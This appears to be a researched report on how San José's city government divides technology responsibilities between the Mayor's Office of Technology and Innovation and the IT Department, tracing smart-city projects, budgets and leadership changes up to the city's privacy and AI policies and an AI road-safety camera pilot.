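# San José's Mayor's Office of Technology and Innovation and the city's IT leadership

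## Who runs technology in San José's city government

San José, the largest city in California's Silicon Valley, divides responsibility for technology between two offices. The Mayor's Office of Technology and Innovation (MOTI) is a small policy and partnerships team on the mayor's staff. The Information Technology Department (ITD) is a city department with just over 100 positions that buys, runs and secures the computer systems the rest of the city government uses. MOTI dates from Mayor Sam Liccardo's 2016 Smart City Vision, a plan that also led to a third team, the Office of Civic Innovation and Digital Strategy, in the city manager's office.

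Both MOTI and ITD now work on artificial intelligence. MOTI promotes it and brings in partners, while ITD reviews and maintains the systems that city staff use. How much each governs depends largely on San José's form of government, in which the mayor does not run the departments.

### Council-manager government

San José has a council-manager government, as many American cities do. Voters elect a council to make policy, and the council hires a professional manager to carry it out. San José's voters choose ten councilmembers by district and a mayor citywide, all for four-year terms. The mayor is the city's political leader, but the role's formal power is to recommend. Under the charter, the mayor recommends "policy, program, and budget priorities", according to the City of San José's *Chief Innovation Officer (Unclassified) (Mayor's Office)* (2026), a recruitment notice for the head of MOTI.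 The mayor and the ten councilmembers then decide together. The council determines policy by adopting ordinances, resolutions and motions, according to the City of San José's *Mayor and City Council*, the chapter on the elected offices in the proposed budget for 2025–26.

The council also appoints the city manager, currently Jennifer Maguire. The City of San José's *List of City Officials* (2026) lists her among five council appointees, with the city attorney, auditor, clerk and independent police auditor. Department heads, including those for police, libraries and information technology, are in a separate list under the manager's deputies. Unlike a mayor of New York, San José's mayor can't replace a department head who resists a project and has to win over the council or the manager instead.

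The mayor's best tool for this is the budget. Each March, under section 1204 of the city charter, the mayor sends the council a message on spending priorities. In *March Budget Message for Fiscal Year 2026-2027*, Mahan (2026) asked the council to direct the city manager to submit a balanced budget guided by his priorities. The City of San José (2026) published the rest of that year's calendar with the city manager's budget message. Maguire presented her proposal on May 1, and study sessions and public hearings were to follow. The mayor's second message was due on June 1, and the council was to vote on it on June 9 and adopt the whole budget on June 16.

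The mayor weighs in at the start of the budget process and again near the end, and the city manager builds the budget around the mayor's message once the council has approved it. This can be quite effective. The Office of Mayor Matt Mahan's *Press Room* describes a paramedic program that Mahan made a priority in the 2026–27 budget, directing the city manager to find the money. The fire department scheduled the program's launch for October 1, 2026. A mayor who wants the city to use a piece of technology can take the same route, but would likewise depend on other people to do the work.

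### The two offices compared

MOTI and ITD differ on almost every formal point.

| | MOTI | ITD |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Chief innovation officer | Chief information officer (CIO) |
| Who appoints the head | The mayor | The city manager |
| Whom the head answers to | The mayor | The city manager |
| How long the post lasts | At will, and no longer than the mayor's term | No link to an elected official's term |
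| What the office can order | Nothing outside its own team | Security measures, the running of city systems, compliance with technology policy |
| Staff | Three people in 2018 | 112 positions proposed for 2025–26 |
| Budget | No line of its own | $42.6 million proposed for 2025–26 |

The City of San José uses "CIO" for both its chief innovation officer and its chief information officer, who directs ITD. Its May 2026 notice abbreviates "Chief Innovation Officer" to CIO, although in technology the initials nearly always mean chief information officer. In this report, CIO refers only to the chief information officer.

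Most public information about the chief innovation officer's powers comes from that same notice. The officer advises the mayor on technology trends, writes MOTI's strategy, represents the city in public, and develops policy and partnerships. The officer is also the "key liaison" to ITD, the public library and the Office of Retirement Services. The listed duties do not include authority to sign a contract for a department, approve a system or direct ITD's staff.

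The chief innovation officer screens the pitches that vendors make to city departments, a duty that comes close to a gatekeeping power. This could matter a good deal in a city surrounded by technology companies, since department heads may take MOTI's interest in a product as the mayor's. It is unclear how binding the screening is, and a vendor that MOTI turns away can presumably still bid when the city invites offers. The officer also raises money from corporate sponsors and foundations and manages relationships with companies such as Nvidia, Adobe and Zoom, so the same person seeks money from the technology industry and screens its sales pitches. The city requires the officer to disclose personal investments, income and business positions, but this rule does not address the office's own interest in keeping its donors happy.

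ITD's authority is more routine but broader. According to the City of San José's *Information Technology Department*, the department's chapter in the 2025–26 proposed budget, ITD administers adherence to technology policy and oversees the city's major technology projects. Its cybersecurity office leads the response to cyberattacks. ITD works with the city's purchasing staff on technology contracts, and it expected to manage 18 business systems it classed as critical and 43 it classed as essential, including the one that runs payroll 26 times a year. Some departments, such as the airport, have their own technology staff, so ITD has to coordinate as well as give direction. But when a city employee wants to connect a new product to the city's network or data, ITD has to make it work and keep it safe. ITD also includes the digital privacy officer, who coordinates the risk reviews that city policy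 requires for AI systems.

### Staff and money

When Rob Lloyd became CIO in the summer of 2016, ITD had an annual operating budget of $21 million and 83 employees, according to CivSource's *San Jose, California Names New CIO*. Norberto Dueñas, the city manager at the time, publicly vouched for him. Nine years later, Maguire proposed $42.6 million and 112 positions, about twice the budget, before adjusting for inflation, and about a third more staff. The budget comparison is rough because the two figures may not cover exactly the same things.

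About $26.6 million of the $42.6 million was for salaries, benefits and overtime. Twenty of the 112 positions belonged to San José 311, the phone, web and app service residents use to report problems and ask for help. The whole city government has around 7,000 positions.

In her May message, the city manager proposed adding $5.0 million to ITD's 2026–27 budget to replace equipment, $825,000 for privacy and AI automation staff, and $554,000 for cybersecurity. She also proposed cutting $236,000 from support for budget and finance software and $193,000 from the help desk. The offices of the mayor and council would lose a combined $383,000. The city was closing a $50.3 million gap in its general fund that year.

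MOTI is much harder to measure. *San José Tackles Open Innovation for Smart Cities* (2018), a student's post on a Harvard site, described a team of three with a modest budget. *Meet The Team*, a staff page from Mayor Matt Mahan's office dating from when Jim Reed was his chief of staff, also lists three people: Stephen Caines as "Chief Innovation & Budget Officer", a deputy chief innovation officer, and one adviser. By then, the team also handled the mayor's budget work.

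The city's accounts do not separate MOTI from the rest of the mayor's staff. The City of San José's *2026-2027 Proposed Operating Budget* has a chapter for ITD but none for MOTI, whose costs fall under the mayor and council. For 2025–26, the city manager proposed $5.2 million for the entire Office of the Mayor, about an eighth of ITD's budget. The forecast behind that figure included a single allocation of roughly $4.1 million for supplies, services and the mayor's unclassified staff (political appointees outside the civil service), according to a City of San José note. That allocation covers MOTI as well as speechwriters, policy advisers and neighborhood organizers. The official count of positions excludes unclassified staff.

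A crude upper estimate of the three-member team's pay is around $650,000 before benefits, or 1.5 percent of ITD's budget. This assumes that all three earn the top advertised salary for the chief innovation officer, about $216,000, which is unlikely. Money from sponsors and foundations would add to MOTI's resources, but they would still be far smaller than the department's.

MOTI may have more influence than its size suggests. In an earlier recruitment notice, *Deputy Chief Innovation Officer (Unclassified) (Mayor's Office)*, the City of San José credited the team with "a significant role in leading the annual Citywide budget process since 2023". A team that scouts for technology and also helps steer the city's budget has much more power than its job titles suggest. But the city's May 2026 notice for a new chief innovation officer neither mentions this role nor lists the budget process among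 the duties, so the role may have belonged to Caines more than to the office.

### From a proposal to a running service

Suppose MOTI hears of software that would let residents report a broken streetlight by text message. The team can try to interest a department in a small trial. The city's Demonstration Partnership Policy, in place since 2011, lets a company show its product on a small scale without going through the full purchasing process. A trial gives the city some evidence, but the mayor needs the budget to provide staff and money for a permanent service.

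The expansion of San José 311 in 2025 followed that path. The mayor's March message, which the council approved, included improvements to the service. The city manager then proposed a budget that gave 311 four positions, three of them new, and $801,172, including $22,000 a year to connect text messaging. The money was also meant to bring development of the system back into ITD and reduce reliance on contractors. ITD estimated that only 57 percent of callers would rate their contact with staff as professional, courteous and knowledgeable that year, against a target of 80 percent. Work on the system was still going on a year later, when the manager proposed another $276,000 for a 311 migration.

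A technology proposal can fail early because the council has other things to pay for. Mahan's five focus areas are homelessness, community safety, clean neighborhoods, the economy and housing. Technology is not among them, so a new system has to help with one of the five to get funding.

The manager may then find money for one year only, as has happened repeatedly with the staff who work on AI. In 2025 the city proposed to keep an ITD analyst who trained employees in AI and supported the GovAI Coalition, the network of public agencies that San José founded, but only until June 30, 2026. ITD was to look for grants after that. The $825,000 for privacy and AI staff in the following year's proposal came from the Budget Stabilization Reserve, which is also one-time money. According to the mayor's June 2026 message, the administration expected only $25 million to remain in that reserve after the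 budget passed. Some of the people who do the department's reviewing therefore depend on a new political decision every spring.

The most common trouble probably comes after everyone has agreed. ITD has to buy the product with the purchasing staff, check its security and privacy, connect it to older systems, train people and then maintain it for years. All of this takes staff, and the city is short of them. The city paused a replacement of its enterprise resource planning system, the software behind its finances and personnel records, because of "organizational capacity limitations", and in 2025 the manager proposed eliminating a vacant position attached to it. She also proposed eliminating a vacant project manager's position, acknowledging that ITD would be less able to take on and oversee new technology. The contingency plan for 2026–27, in case voters rejected a hotel tax increase, would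 have removed two more project management positions from ITD. These cuts would make it harder to turn a pilot into a service, even though a mayor could still announce one quickly.

A student writing about MOTI on Harvard's site in 2018 thought the form of government was part of the problem, since new ideas scale more slowly when several parties share responsibility. One reader replied that the split could also help. City managers are not elected and tend to stay longer than mayors, so a manager who believes in a project can keep it going under the next mayor. Both points seem right, since the split slows a project at the start but protects it once permanent staff are responsible for it.

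### Who holds the posts in December 2026

Khaled Tawfik is San José's chief information officer. The city's list of officials, updated in June 2026, shows him as head of information technology, and there is no sign of a change since then.

It is less clear who is now chief innovation officer. Caines, who held the post under Mahan, has left for Results for America, a nonprofit that promotes the use of evidence in government. Results for America's *Stephen Caines* describes him as the former chief innovation officer and budget director of the mayor's office. He was evidently still involved on May 18, 2026, when the notice for his replacement was posted, because it listed him as the contact for questions. By June, he and his deputy, Smita Bhattacharjee, were no longer on the mayor's staff roster, although an earlier roster from the City of San José includes them both. Of the three people on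 the old budget and innovation team, only the adviser, Keith Hertzberg, remained.

The mayor's office planned to start reviewing applications on June 8. Its press room includes items from as late as the autumn but no announcement of a successor. The June roster lists several new names but no job titles below chief of staff, so it doesn't show whether someone had already taken over the work. The post may be vacant, or Mahan may have filled it without announcing it. Whoever takes it will serve at his pleasure, and the appointment cannot run past December 31, 2028, when his term ends.

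## The Smart City Vision and the offices built to carry it out

When voters elected Sam Liccardo mayor in 2014, San José was still recovering from massive service cuts after the Great Recession, and its leaders were fighting over employee benefits, according to KQED's *We're Finally Paving Our Streets*. Two years earlier, the auditor had written in a City of San José (2012) audit that the city "operates with 20th century technology".

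Little had improved by early 2016. Almost 30 percent of ITD's positions were vacant, and some major systems had taken as long as five years to get from planning to launch, according to the San José Office of the City Auditor's *Technology Deployments* (2016). None of the major projects the auditors reviewed had a project manager from the start. The auditors listed six technology plans and studies since 1994, but thought many of the weaknesses described in the 2000 plan remained.

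Liccardo hired Shireen Santosham as chief innovation officer in early 2016. She came from GSMA, the mobile phone industry's association, where she had worked on getting women online (Douglas, 2018, *Shireen Santosham*). MOTI developed around her, and its exact founding date is hard to pin down. A 2016 City of San José announcement calls her the mayor's "Director of Innovation". By November 2017 she was using the name MOTI in her testimony to Congress, *The Race to 5G and Its Potential to Revolutionize American Competitiveness* (Santosham, 2017).

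### The five aims

The council unanimously approved the Smart City Vision on March 29, 2016, with the goal of making San José the most innovative city in America by 2020. City staff had started work on it about a year earlier, according to StateScoop's *San Jose moves ahead with plan to become most innovative city*. They modeled it on the Green Vision, a 2007 sustainability plan. Santosham hoped the new plan would also re-energize a workforce worn down by what she called "eight years of fiscal tightening".

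The City of San José's *Smart City Vision* has five aims, with several promises under each. These are some of the more concrete ones:

- Safe city: use data on graffiti complaints and truancy to help predict crime "hot spots", and use machine learning to improve traffic flow and find dangerous intersections.
- Inclusive city: bring free or cheap broadband, at one gigabit per second or faster, to several low-income communities.
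- User-friendly city: let people submit every city form and permit application online.
- Sustainable city: put sensors on city streets quickly, and explore on-demand transport apps to cut greenhouse gas emissions.
- Demonstration city: set up a zone where companies can test self-driving cars and other new products.

The crime prediction idea would probably face much closer scrutiny today. Truancy records are about children, and graffiti complaints depend on who complains as well as where the graffiti is. Police who rely on such data could send more patrols to neighborhoods they already watch closely. The Vision lists privacy among its values but has no procedure for checking a system before the city uses it, and the city's privacy policy dates only from 2020. The city's January 2017 list of priority projects included a "Safe City Strategy", led by the police department, with predictive analytics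 as one possibility, but it is unclear whether the police ever put the idea into practice.

### Why the work went to the city manager

Liccardo could win the council's support for these aims, but departments he didn't run would do most of the work. The Vision therefore called for a new innovation office under the city manager to "direct and drive results". The chief innovation officer would only "help guide" the work, and a council committee would track progress. The mayor's office continued to deal with companies and foundations that wanted to help.

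The city created the Office of Civic Innovation and Digital Strategy in August 2016. Kip Harkness, formerly director of technology engagement at PayPal, led it as a deputy city manager. Steven DiNoto came from Amazon to be its director, according to i360Gov's *Office of Civic Innovation, New City Officials Help Further San Jose*. Harkness's rank mattered because he worked for the same manager as the department heads and could bring them together in a group called the Civic Innovation Cabinet.

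ITD was the other obvious choice to do the work, but it had so many vacancies that it probably could not take on a citywide program while keeping old systems running.

### How 100 projects became 21

The new office's first big job was to decide what to leave out. Harkness (2017), in *Innovation Roadmap & Council Committee Workplan*, explained to the council how his team and the department heads had done this. They began with about 100 projects that were already under way, planned or under consideration, and assessed each on four points:

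- Impact: how many people the project would affect, and how much each would gain.
- Risk: how unfamiliar the work was, from things the city does many times a day to things nobody in the world has done.
- Effort: how much time, money and staff it would need.
- Core: whether the service was something the city had to provide because nobody else could, or something it had no business providing.

They then sorted the projects by risk and effort, with a different rule for each combination.

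| | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Copy what has worked elsewhere | Choose only a few, with very high impact |
| Higher risk | Accept that many will fail, and choose ones with a large payoff | Avoid unless the law or a core service requires it, and test a small piece first |

When projects fell in the same box, the group preferred those that had a higher impact and were more clearly the city's job. The lead departments then had to commit to their projects. This seems a sensible way to choose, especially for a city short of project managers. But the memo contains no scores, weights or cutoffs, so an outsider can't tell how close any of the decisions were. The department heads were also judging both their own projects and one another's.

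The final list had 21 projects. Seven were large citywide systems, such as new permitting software and a new website. Thirteen were strategies, demonstrations or pilots, including a plan to convert 40,000 streetlights to LEDs at no cost to the city. The last was a six-month training program for staff. Of the other 20 projects, the city manager's office led six, the transportation department four, ITD and public works three each, and four other departments one each. The mayor's office led none, less than a year after the council had approved the mayor's plan.

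The council accepted the roadmap 11–0 on January 27, 2017, according to the City of San José's *Special Minutes of the City Council* (2017). Harkness had described the method as a way to get from "the interesting many to the vital few", but the list grew to 49 projects by November 2019, and an undated City of San José presentation on the next version counts 133.

### ITD under Rob Lloyd

Rob Lloyd became CIO in July 2016, after running technology for governments in Arizona, Oregon and Colorado. In 2017–18 ITD set up a project office whose managers wrote a charter for each project, stating its purpose, budget, staff and timeline. ITD had 80 positions in 2018–19, slightly fewer than before Lloyd arrived. Liccardo later used his June budget message to add six positions to the project office.

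In November 2019 the auditors returned to review five of the city's projects. All had missed at least one of their goals, according to the San José Office of the City Auditor's *Technology Deployments* (2019).

| Project | Original plan | Status in November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Business tax system | Less than one year | Abandoned after four years |
| City website | Nine months | More than two years, with launch expected that month |
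| Permitting system | Launch in 2018 | Launched over a year late |
| Parking garage system | Finish in September 2019 | Finish expected in early 2020 |
| My San José, the 311 app | All agreed features at launch | Launched early in 2017, with many features added later |

Because of the delays, the contract for the permitting system's outside project manager grew from $270,000 to $630,000, and the city had to keep paying for the old business tax software it had meant to replace.

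The auditors chose these projects partly for their cost and troubled contracts, so the five don't represent all of the city's technology work. But four were among the seven large systems on Harkness's roadmap. The business tax system is the hardest to reconcile with his method. Many cities bill businesses for taxes, so his group would presumably have rated the project lower risk and higher effort, a combination he described as "almost a sure success".

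Probably less than half of this was ITD's fault. Departments usually ran their own projects, and the finance department led the business tax system project. ITD checked a project's technical requirements when another department asked it to, typically by filing a help desk ticket. In several cases, its staff became more involved only after a project was in trouble. Only one of the five projects had a charter at the start, and the auditors wanted the city to require one for every project. ITD drafted a policy to do that, but it was still in final review about two years later, according to a City of San José status report.

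### Getting residents online

Santosham's largest effort focused on internet access. About 95,000 residents had no broadband, and the city worked with Stanford University to survey nearly 700 low-income families about the reasons. The two main barriers were the cost of service and the cost of devices. Of the people without broadband at home, 60 percent said they couldn't afford even $9 a month, so the discount plans most companies offered were still too expensive for many of them.

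The city decided to raise the money from phone companies, which wanted to put small cells, the compact antennas that 5G networks need in large numbers, on its streetlights. In June 2018 Santosham announced agreements with AT&T, Verizon and Mobilitie. Government Technology reported that AT&T and Verizon would install about 4,000 small cells between them, and that the three companies would contribute $24 million to a Digital Inclusion Fund. The fund aimed to connect 50,000 households over ten years at speeds of at least 25 megabits per second, according to Axios' *San Jose approves first step to connect 50,000 unserved residents to broadband* (2020). That is a fortieth of the gigabit speed in the Vision, but enough for schoolwork and video calls.

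The phone companies accepted San José's approach without much enthusiasm. When a federal communications commissioner proposed it as a template for other cities, Verizon and AT&T both objected, according to the Benton Institute's *Verizon, AT&T to other cities*. Verizon complained that reaching the agreement had not been "quick or easy".

City staff got much faster at issuing permits. They approved five in all of 2017 and more than 70 a week by early 2020, according to *San José, California, USA*, a profile by What Works Cities, a Bloomberg Philanthropies program that certifies cities for their use of data. Construction was slower, with just over 250 small cells working and another 1,479 under construction in June 2020.

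The fund relied on rent from the small cells, and part of that rent also paid for running the program. At $750 per small cell per year, the city would need to collect rent on about 3,200 of them for a full decade to raise $24 million. In 2020 it was far short of that.

The council approved the first grants in February 2020. By that summer the fund had given local nonprofits 23 grants totaling $1 million, meant to connect 4,000 households within a year. The nonprofit that managed the grants gave the job back to the city in September 2023. The California Emerging Technology Fund's *2019-2023 San José Digital Inclusion Partnership* attributes the change to "changing circumstances in the broadband industry". There seems to be no public count of how many of the 50,000 households the fund has connected.

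### The Facebook trial

In April 2016, soon after the council approved the Vision, the city announced that Facebook would test Terragraph, its new wireless system, by providing free gigabit Wi-Fi downtown. The mayor's office said the service would be ready in late 2016. More than a year after the announcement, the public still couldn't use it, and neither Facebook nor the city would say when it would be available, according to Government Technology's *Facebook Pilot Test to Determine Future of Delayed Gigabit Internet Project*.

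Some of the delay came from the technology. Oxygen and water absorb Terragraph's very high-frequency signal, so Facebook needed devices on about 250 light poles, no more than 820 feet apart. City staff had to check that each one was secure and that the traffic lights still worked afterward. Harkness also told colleagues that the hardware was unfinished, people on the project had changed, and the two sides had not settled questions about resources.

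In November 2016, according to city emails, an ITD manager told Lloyd that Facebook and a contractor expected the city to supply extra network switches. ITD had no budget for them and, as far as the manager knew, the city had never offered them. The mayor's office had announced a launch date before anyone had settled who would pay for the equipment.

In 2018 Facebook's devices were still in internal testing, according to Douglas. It is unclear how the trial ended.

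### 311, awards and the 2020 goal

My San José, later renamed San José 311, was the most successful of the large projects. Residents used it to report abandoned vehicles, graffiti, illegal dumping, potholes and broken streetlights, and by 2020 it was handling 165,000 requests a year. The average first response time to abandoned vehicle reports fell from 15 days to four within a year. Crews cleared illegal dumping in less than a week, down from as long as six months.

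The app was not the only reason for this, because the city also hired more cleanup workers, though it used data from the app to justify hiring them. The app's main weakness was language support. The city had dropped translation features from the first version and in 2020 was still planning to add Spanish and Vietnamese, although 57 percent of residents speak a language other than English at home.

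The Vision has no measure of whether San José had become the most innovative city in America by then, so awards are the closest available evidence. San José took first place in the Center for Digital Government's annual awards in 2020 and 2021, according to the City of Seattle's *Seattle's Next Chief Technology Officer* (2024). The 2021 prize was for cities with at least 500,000 people. Lloyd's teams won more than 30 national awards in all, according to Industry Insider's *San Jose Promotes CIO Lloyd to Deputy City Manager*.

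Those awards are evidence that San José compared well with other large cities. But a city can rank first and still deliver its projects late if the others do no better, and Lloyd seemed to think that most did not. As deputy city manager, he said that after about 15 years of smart-city work across the country, great projects were still "exceptions rather than the mode". In StateScoop's *Why community engagement is the next phase of 'smart cities'*, he attributed this to cities imposing technology on residents instead of working with them. That may be true of sensors and cameras, but it doesn't explain the failure of a business tax system, where poor planning and thin staffing seem to have mattered more.

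### Changes of leadership

Santosham announced her resignation in January 2020. Jordan Sun, a former US Army technology officer, replaced her on June 1, according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose hires a new innovation chief to bridge digital divide*. He arrived during the pandemic and planned to combine internet access with services such as job retraining and financial literacy classes.

Clay Garner, who had joined MOTI in 2019 after working at Google, succeeded Sun in January 2022. The City of San José (2021) press release about his appointment is dated January 19, 2021, but the year is almost certainly a typo. StateScoop's *San Jose, Calif., names new innovation chief* reported that Liccardo announced the appointment on a Wednesday, and January 19 fell on a Wednesday in 2022, not 2021. Wray (2022) also interviewed Garner on January 27, 2022, in *San Jose's new Chief Innovation Officer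 outlines his priorities*.

Garner had already worked on several of MOTI's pandemic projects. In one, the office worked with AT&T to distribute 15,800 Wi-Fi hotspots. In another, it and the wireless company Helium asked residents to host small devices that earned cryptocurrency, which the city would use to subsidize internet service for low-income families. As chief innovation officer, Garner inherited Liccardo's goal of connecting 300,000 residents by the end of 2022.

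He left on December 31, 2022, as Liccardo's term ended. In StateScoop's *San Jose, Calif., chief innovation officer to stand down*, he described a team of young technologists working on a "shoestring budget". He also said the city had tested lidar, which uses lasers to detect vehicles and pedestrians, to make its streets safer, but had struggled to expand it beyond a pilot.

City Manager Jennifer Maguire promoted Lloyd to deputy city manager in December 2021, and he oversaw the airport, the transportation department and ITD. He left to become Seattle's interim chief technology officer in June 2024.

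The Office of Civic Innovation and Digital Strategy no longer seems to exist as a separate team. Dolan Beckel was its director in early 2020. It is unclear when the office closed or when Harkness left. According to the City of San José's *City Innovation*, ITD now leads innovation across city services, including AI and digital privacy.

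## How privacy review grew into rules for AI

San José's rules for AI grew out of its rules for personal data. In May 2018 the city set up a Digital Privacy Working Group of staff from across the government, according to the City of San José's *Digital Privacy Advisory Task Force*. The city lists nine members, including ITD, the police department, the city attorney's office and MOTI. None of the privacy, AI and data policies the city has adopted since mentions MOTI.

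A public task force first met that November. It has up to ten members from businesses, nonprofits and the community, and it can only advise. The city lists no task force meetings between February 2020 and August 2021, probably because of the pandemic. The council's Digital Privacy Policy dates from December 8, 2020, in the middle of that gap, so any advice the task force gave on the final text must have come before the gap or in writing.

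The City of San José's *Digital Privacy Policy* (2020) covers information that could identify a member of the public, such as names, images and location data. Departments must tell people when they collect it, collect only what they need, and delete or anonymize it on schedule. They may use "predictive or automated systems" to support decisions, but a person must have some part in the decision.

Under the policy, the city manager also names a chief privacy officer, who reviews new technology with the chief information security officer. If the two want a department to change a project, they recommend the change to the city manager, who can order it. A council committee monitors the work.

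The policy has large exceptions. Emergency responders may collect data in ways it wouldn't otherwise allow, and the duty to notify people does not apply to the police and fire departments, which have their own policies. But police technology still goes through privacy review. The City of San José's *Privacy in Practice* describes how the police department got its automated license plate readers. The city consulted about 100 community organizations and more than 200 families, and the council approved the rules for using the data on September 20, 2022.

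The same page describes four proposals that the city rejected:

- Cameras to identify and track homeless people.
- Bands to track schoolchildren's health and location, for which the vendor would have paid the city $10,000.
- Light poles with cameras that did not handle video securely.
- A shared database that would have let other police agencies see San José's license plate data, possibly to investigate people's immigration status.

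### Khaled Tawfik and the first AI rules

Khaled Tawfik became San José's CIO on April 18, 2022. He had been CIO of Irvine, California, since 2016 and had previously spent 15 years at Los Angeles County's public works department, according to Wood, in *San Jose, Calif., hires Irvine CIO as new IT chief*. Rob Lloyd had been doing the CIO's job alongside his new one as deputy city manager.

Tawfik's first priority was hiring, which is difficult because the city competes with Silicon Valley companies for staff. Hiring was still a priority two years later, when he told Government Technology's *San Jose CIO* that the city's AI work was helping to attract people. He also wanted the city to find and fix problems before residents reported them, for example by repairing a crack in the road before it became a pothole.

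By then the privacy staff had extended their reviews to AI. ITD's Digital Privacy Office started a public inventory of AI systems in January 2023, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide (2024). That July the office updated the City of San José's *Digital Privacy and AI Manual* (2023), which covered both privacy and AI reviews and promised decisions "based on precedent".

The city released its first guidelines on generative AI, meaning tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images, on July 20, 2023. Under the current version, the City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025), staff must check every fact, label all AI-generated images and video, and keep private information out of any tool the city hasn't approved. The city has since loosened some of the rules. It began issuing ChatGPT licenses in January 2025, and that April it moved coding from the list of prohibited uses to the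 high-risk list.

Staff must also fill in a form when they use generative AI for a new kind of task. The answers are anonymous, so ITD can use them to plan training but not to identify who broke a rule.

The city then compared its program with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It graded itself on 72 items, from 1 for no action yet to 4 for practices that were in place and constantly improving. A 2 meant that work was at an early stage.

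| Part of the framework | What it covers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Understanding where and how the city uses AI, and the risks that follow | 2.8 |
| Govern | Building a culture of managing risk | 2.3 |
| Manage | Setting priorities among risks and acting on them | 2.3 |
| Measure | Analyzing and tracking risks | 1.7 |

The staff attributed the low score for measurement partly to items about developing AI models, since the city buys most of its systems. That is fair, but they also found that the city needed procedures for stress testing, recording errors and noticing when a system gets worse over time, which a city needs just as much when it buys its AI as when it builds it. They recommended a formal AI policy, more training and better ways for users to report problems. They found the exercise "overly tedious and time-consuming", partly because many of the items overlapped.

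### What the AI Policy requires

The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) took effect on June 28, 2024. Tawfik and City Manager Jennifer Maguire signed it. It is an administrative policy and, unlike the privacy policy, did not come from the council. It covers every AI system the city deploys and binds employees, contractors and volunteers.

The policy has eight principles: effectiveness, transparency, equity, accountability, human-centered design, privacy, security and safety, and workforce empowerment. They are so broad that a violation would often be hard to prove. Workforce empowerment, for example, means training and collaboration but includes no promise about jobs. In March 2026 AFSCME Local 101, the city's largest public-sector union, proposed a contract term that would bar the city from using AI to replace workers, according to StateScoop's *San Jose, California,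 city leaders vote to make AI coalition an independent nonprofit*.

The division of work is more specific.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| CIO | Manages the AI Handbook, which contains the detailed procedures, and decides whether a failing system may stay in use |
| Digital privacy officer | Coordinates AI reviews and requests technical documents |
| Chief information security officer | Oversees the security of AI systems |
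| Finance Department | Asks vendors to disclose their use of AI and to supply the documents |
| Anyone buying, building or using AI for the city | Follows the principles, gets an AI review and reports harm |

The first three all work in ITD. MOTI has no role.

The policy lists five prohibited uses:

- Real-time and covert biometric identification, such as secretly recognizing people by their faces.
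- Emotion analysis, including software that infers feelings from a person's face or movements.
- Fully automated decisions that substantially affect people's rights or safety, without meaningful human oversight.
- Social scoring, which means tracking and classifying people by their behavior, social and economic status, or personal characteristics.
- Manipulating people's thinking or behavior.

Some of these rules are ambiguous. It is unclear whether the city could use live facial recognition if it put up signs, because the ban refers to identification that is both "real-time and covert". The policy also doesn't define meaningful oversight, and a clerk who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may provide little of it.

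Employees who learn that an AI system has caused harm have 24 hours to tell their supervisor, the digital privacy officer and the Office of Employee Relations. If staff or the privacy officer find that a system no longer has "a positive outcome to the City", the city must stop using it unless the CIO grants an exception. The CIO can also approve a gradual shutdown when a sudden one would disrupt services. Employees who violate the policy can lose their jobs, and vendors can face claims for breach of contract.

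### How an AI review works

The City of San José's *AI Handbook* (2024) describes the review in seven steps, from a department's first proposal to annual monitoring. A review starts when a department asks to buy a system that includes AI, or when a vendor changes a product the city already uses. The handbook's test for AI is broad, and a purchasing officer should suspect that a product includes AI even if the company only advertises it as "personalized" or "adaptive".

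The digital privacy officer then estimates the risk by asking whether people can opt out of the system and how badly it could harm them. The harm depends on several things:

- whether the system makes a forecast or a decision
- how closely a person oversees it
- what part of life it affects
- how long the effects last
- whether anyone can reverse them

Low-risk systems, such as software that matches people to appointment times, do not go through the full review. When the risk level is unclear, the officer should choose the higher one.

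The handbook dates from March 2024, three months before the policy, and the two are not fully consistent. The handbook lists real-time facial recognition as an example of a high-risk system, but the policy may now prohibit it. It also lists an autonomous weapon that chooses its own targets, so the examples probably didn't all come from requests by San José's departments.

For a riskier system, the department fills in an impact assessment, which must explain why it wants to automate the task, whom a mistake would affect and who can shut the system off. The vendor fills in an AI FactSheet about the system's training data, performance, biases and the conditions in which it works poorly. The privacy officer consults the public if the risk is significant, then decides with the cybersecurity office whether to approve the system. Some systems also need the council's approval.

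The FactSheet depends on vendors giving useful answers. *Disclosure or Marketing* (2026), the first study of completed FactSheets, found that government agencies struggled to interpret them. The form has 23 open-ended questions, so a company can reply with sales copy where a reviewer needs an error rate. San José's privacy officer can press the vendor for more, but this takes time and the team is small. A photo from the December 2024 summit, on the City of San José's *GovAI Coalition Summit* page, shows Tawfik with the privacy and AI team: chief privacy officer Albert Gehami and two analysts.

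### The road safety pilot

In December 2023 the city began testing cameras that use AI to spot potholes, illegal dumping and other street problems. In the first phase, one city vehicle drove a set route in District 10, and four vendors tried their software on its footage. A $260,000 grant from the Toyota Mobility Foundation paid for the next 18 months, according to Cities Today's *San José applies AI to improve street safety*. The city planned to put cameras on more vehicles, such as street sweepers.

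The pilot's risk level is not obvious. People on the street can't opt out of a passing camera, but the system's usual output is a pothole report, and a mistaken report is easy to fix. The city presumably rated the pilot at least medium risk, because it wrote a data usage protocol, which sets rules for handling the data and isn't required for low-risk systems.

The protocol in the City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* allows the city to use footage to look for parking violations, abandoned vehicles, road damage, large items of trash and graffiti. It forbids using the footage to identify people or investigate immigration status. The police can't watch live, but they can ask for stored footage. Within a month, the city must delete the data or blur faces, addresses and license plates.

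These rules are fairly strict for a pothole camera, but the notice to the public is weak. The protocol calls for a decal stating that a city vehicle is present, which wouldn't tell a passerby about the camera. The city also promised to notify residents along the route, and in February 2025 it held community meetings on the second phase, with slides in English, Spanish, Vietnamese and Chinese.

The protocol also included a commitment to publish findings after the pilot, which was due to end in 2024. The pilot continued, and ITD published the *Road Safety Conditions Pilot AI Object Detection Initiative Status Report* in spring 2025 (Thorpe, 2025).

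In September the city announced in *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025) that the system had identified potholes with 97 percent accuracy and trash or debris with 88 percent. The announcement listed press contacts from ITD and the mayor's office. The system had also flagged nearly 70 percent of problems before residents reported them, according to StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects*.

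These are good results, but "accuracy" could mean either that 97 of every 100 objects the system flagged were potholes, in which case crews would waste few trips, or that the system found 97 of every 100 potholes on the route. The 70 percent figure also depends on where the vehicles drove and how often people there use 311. A city spokesperson told Cities Today that the technology was still being tested and that ITD would evaluate the data (*San José reports 97 percent pothole detection in AI pilot*).

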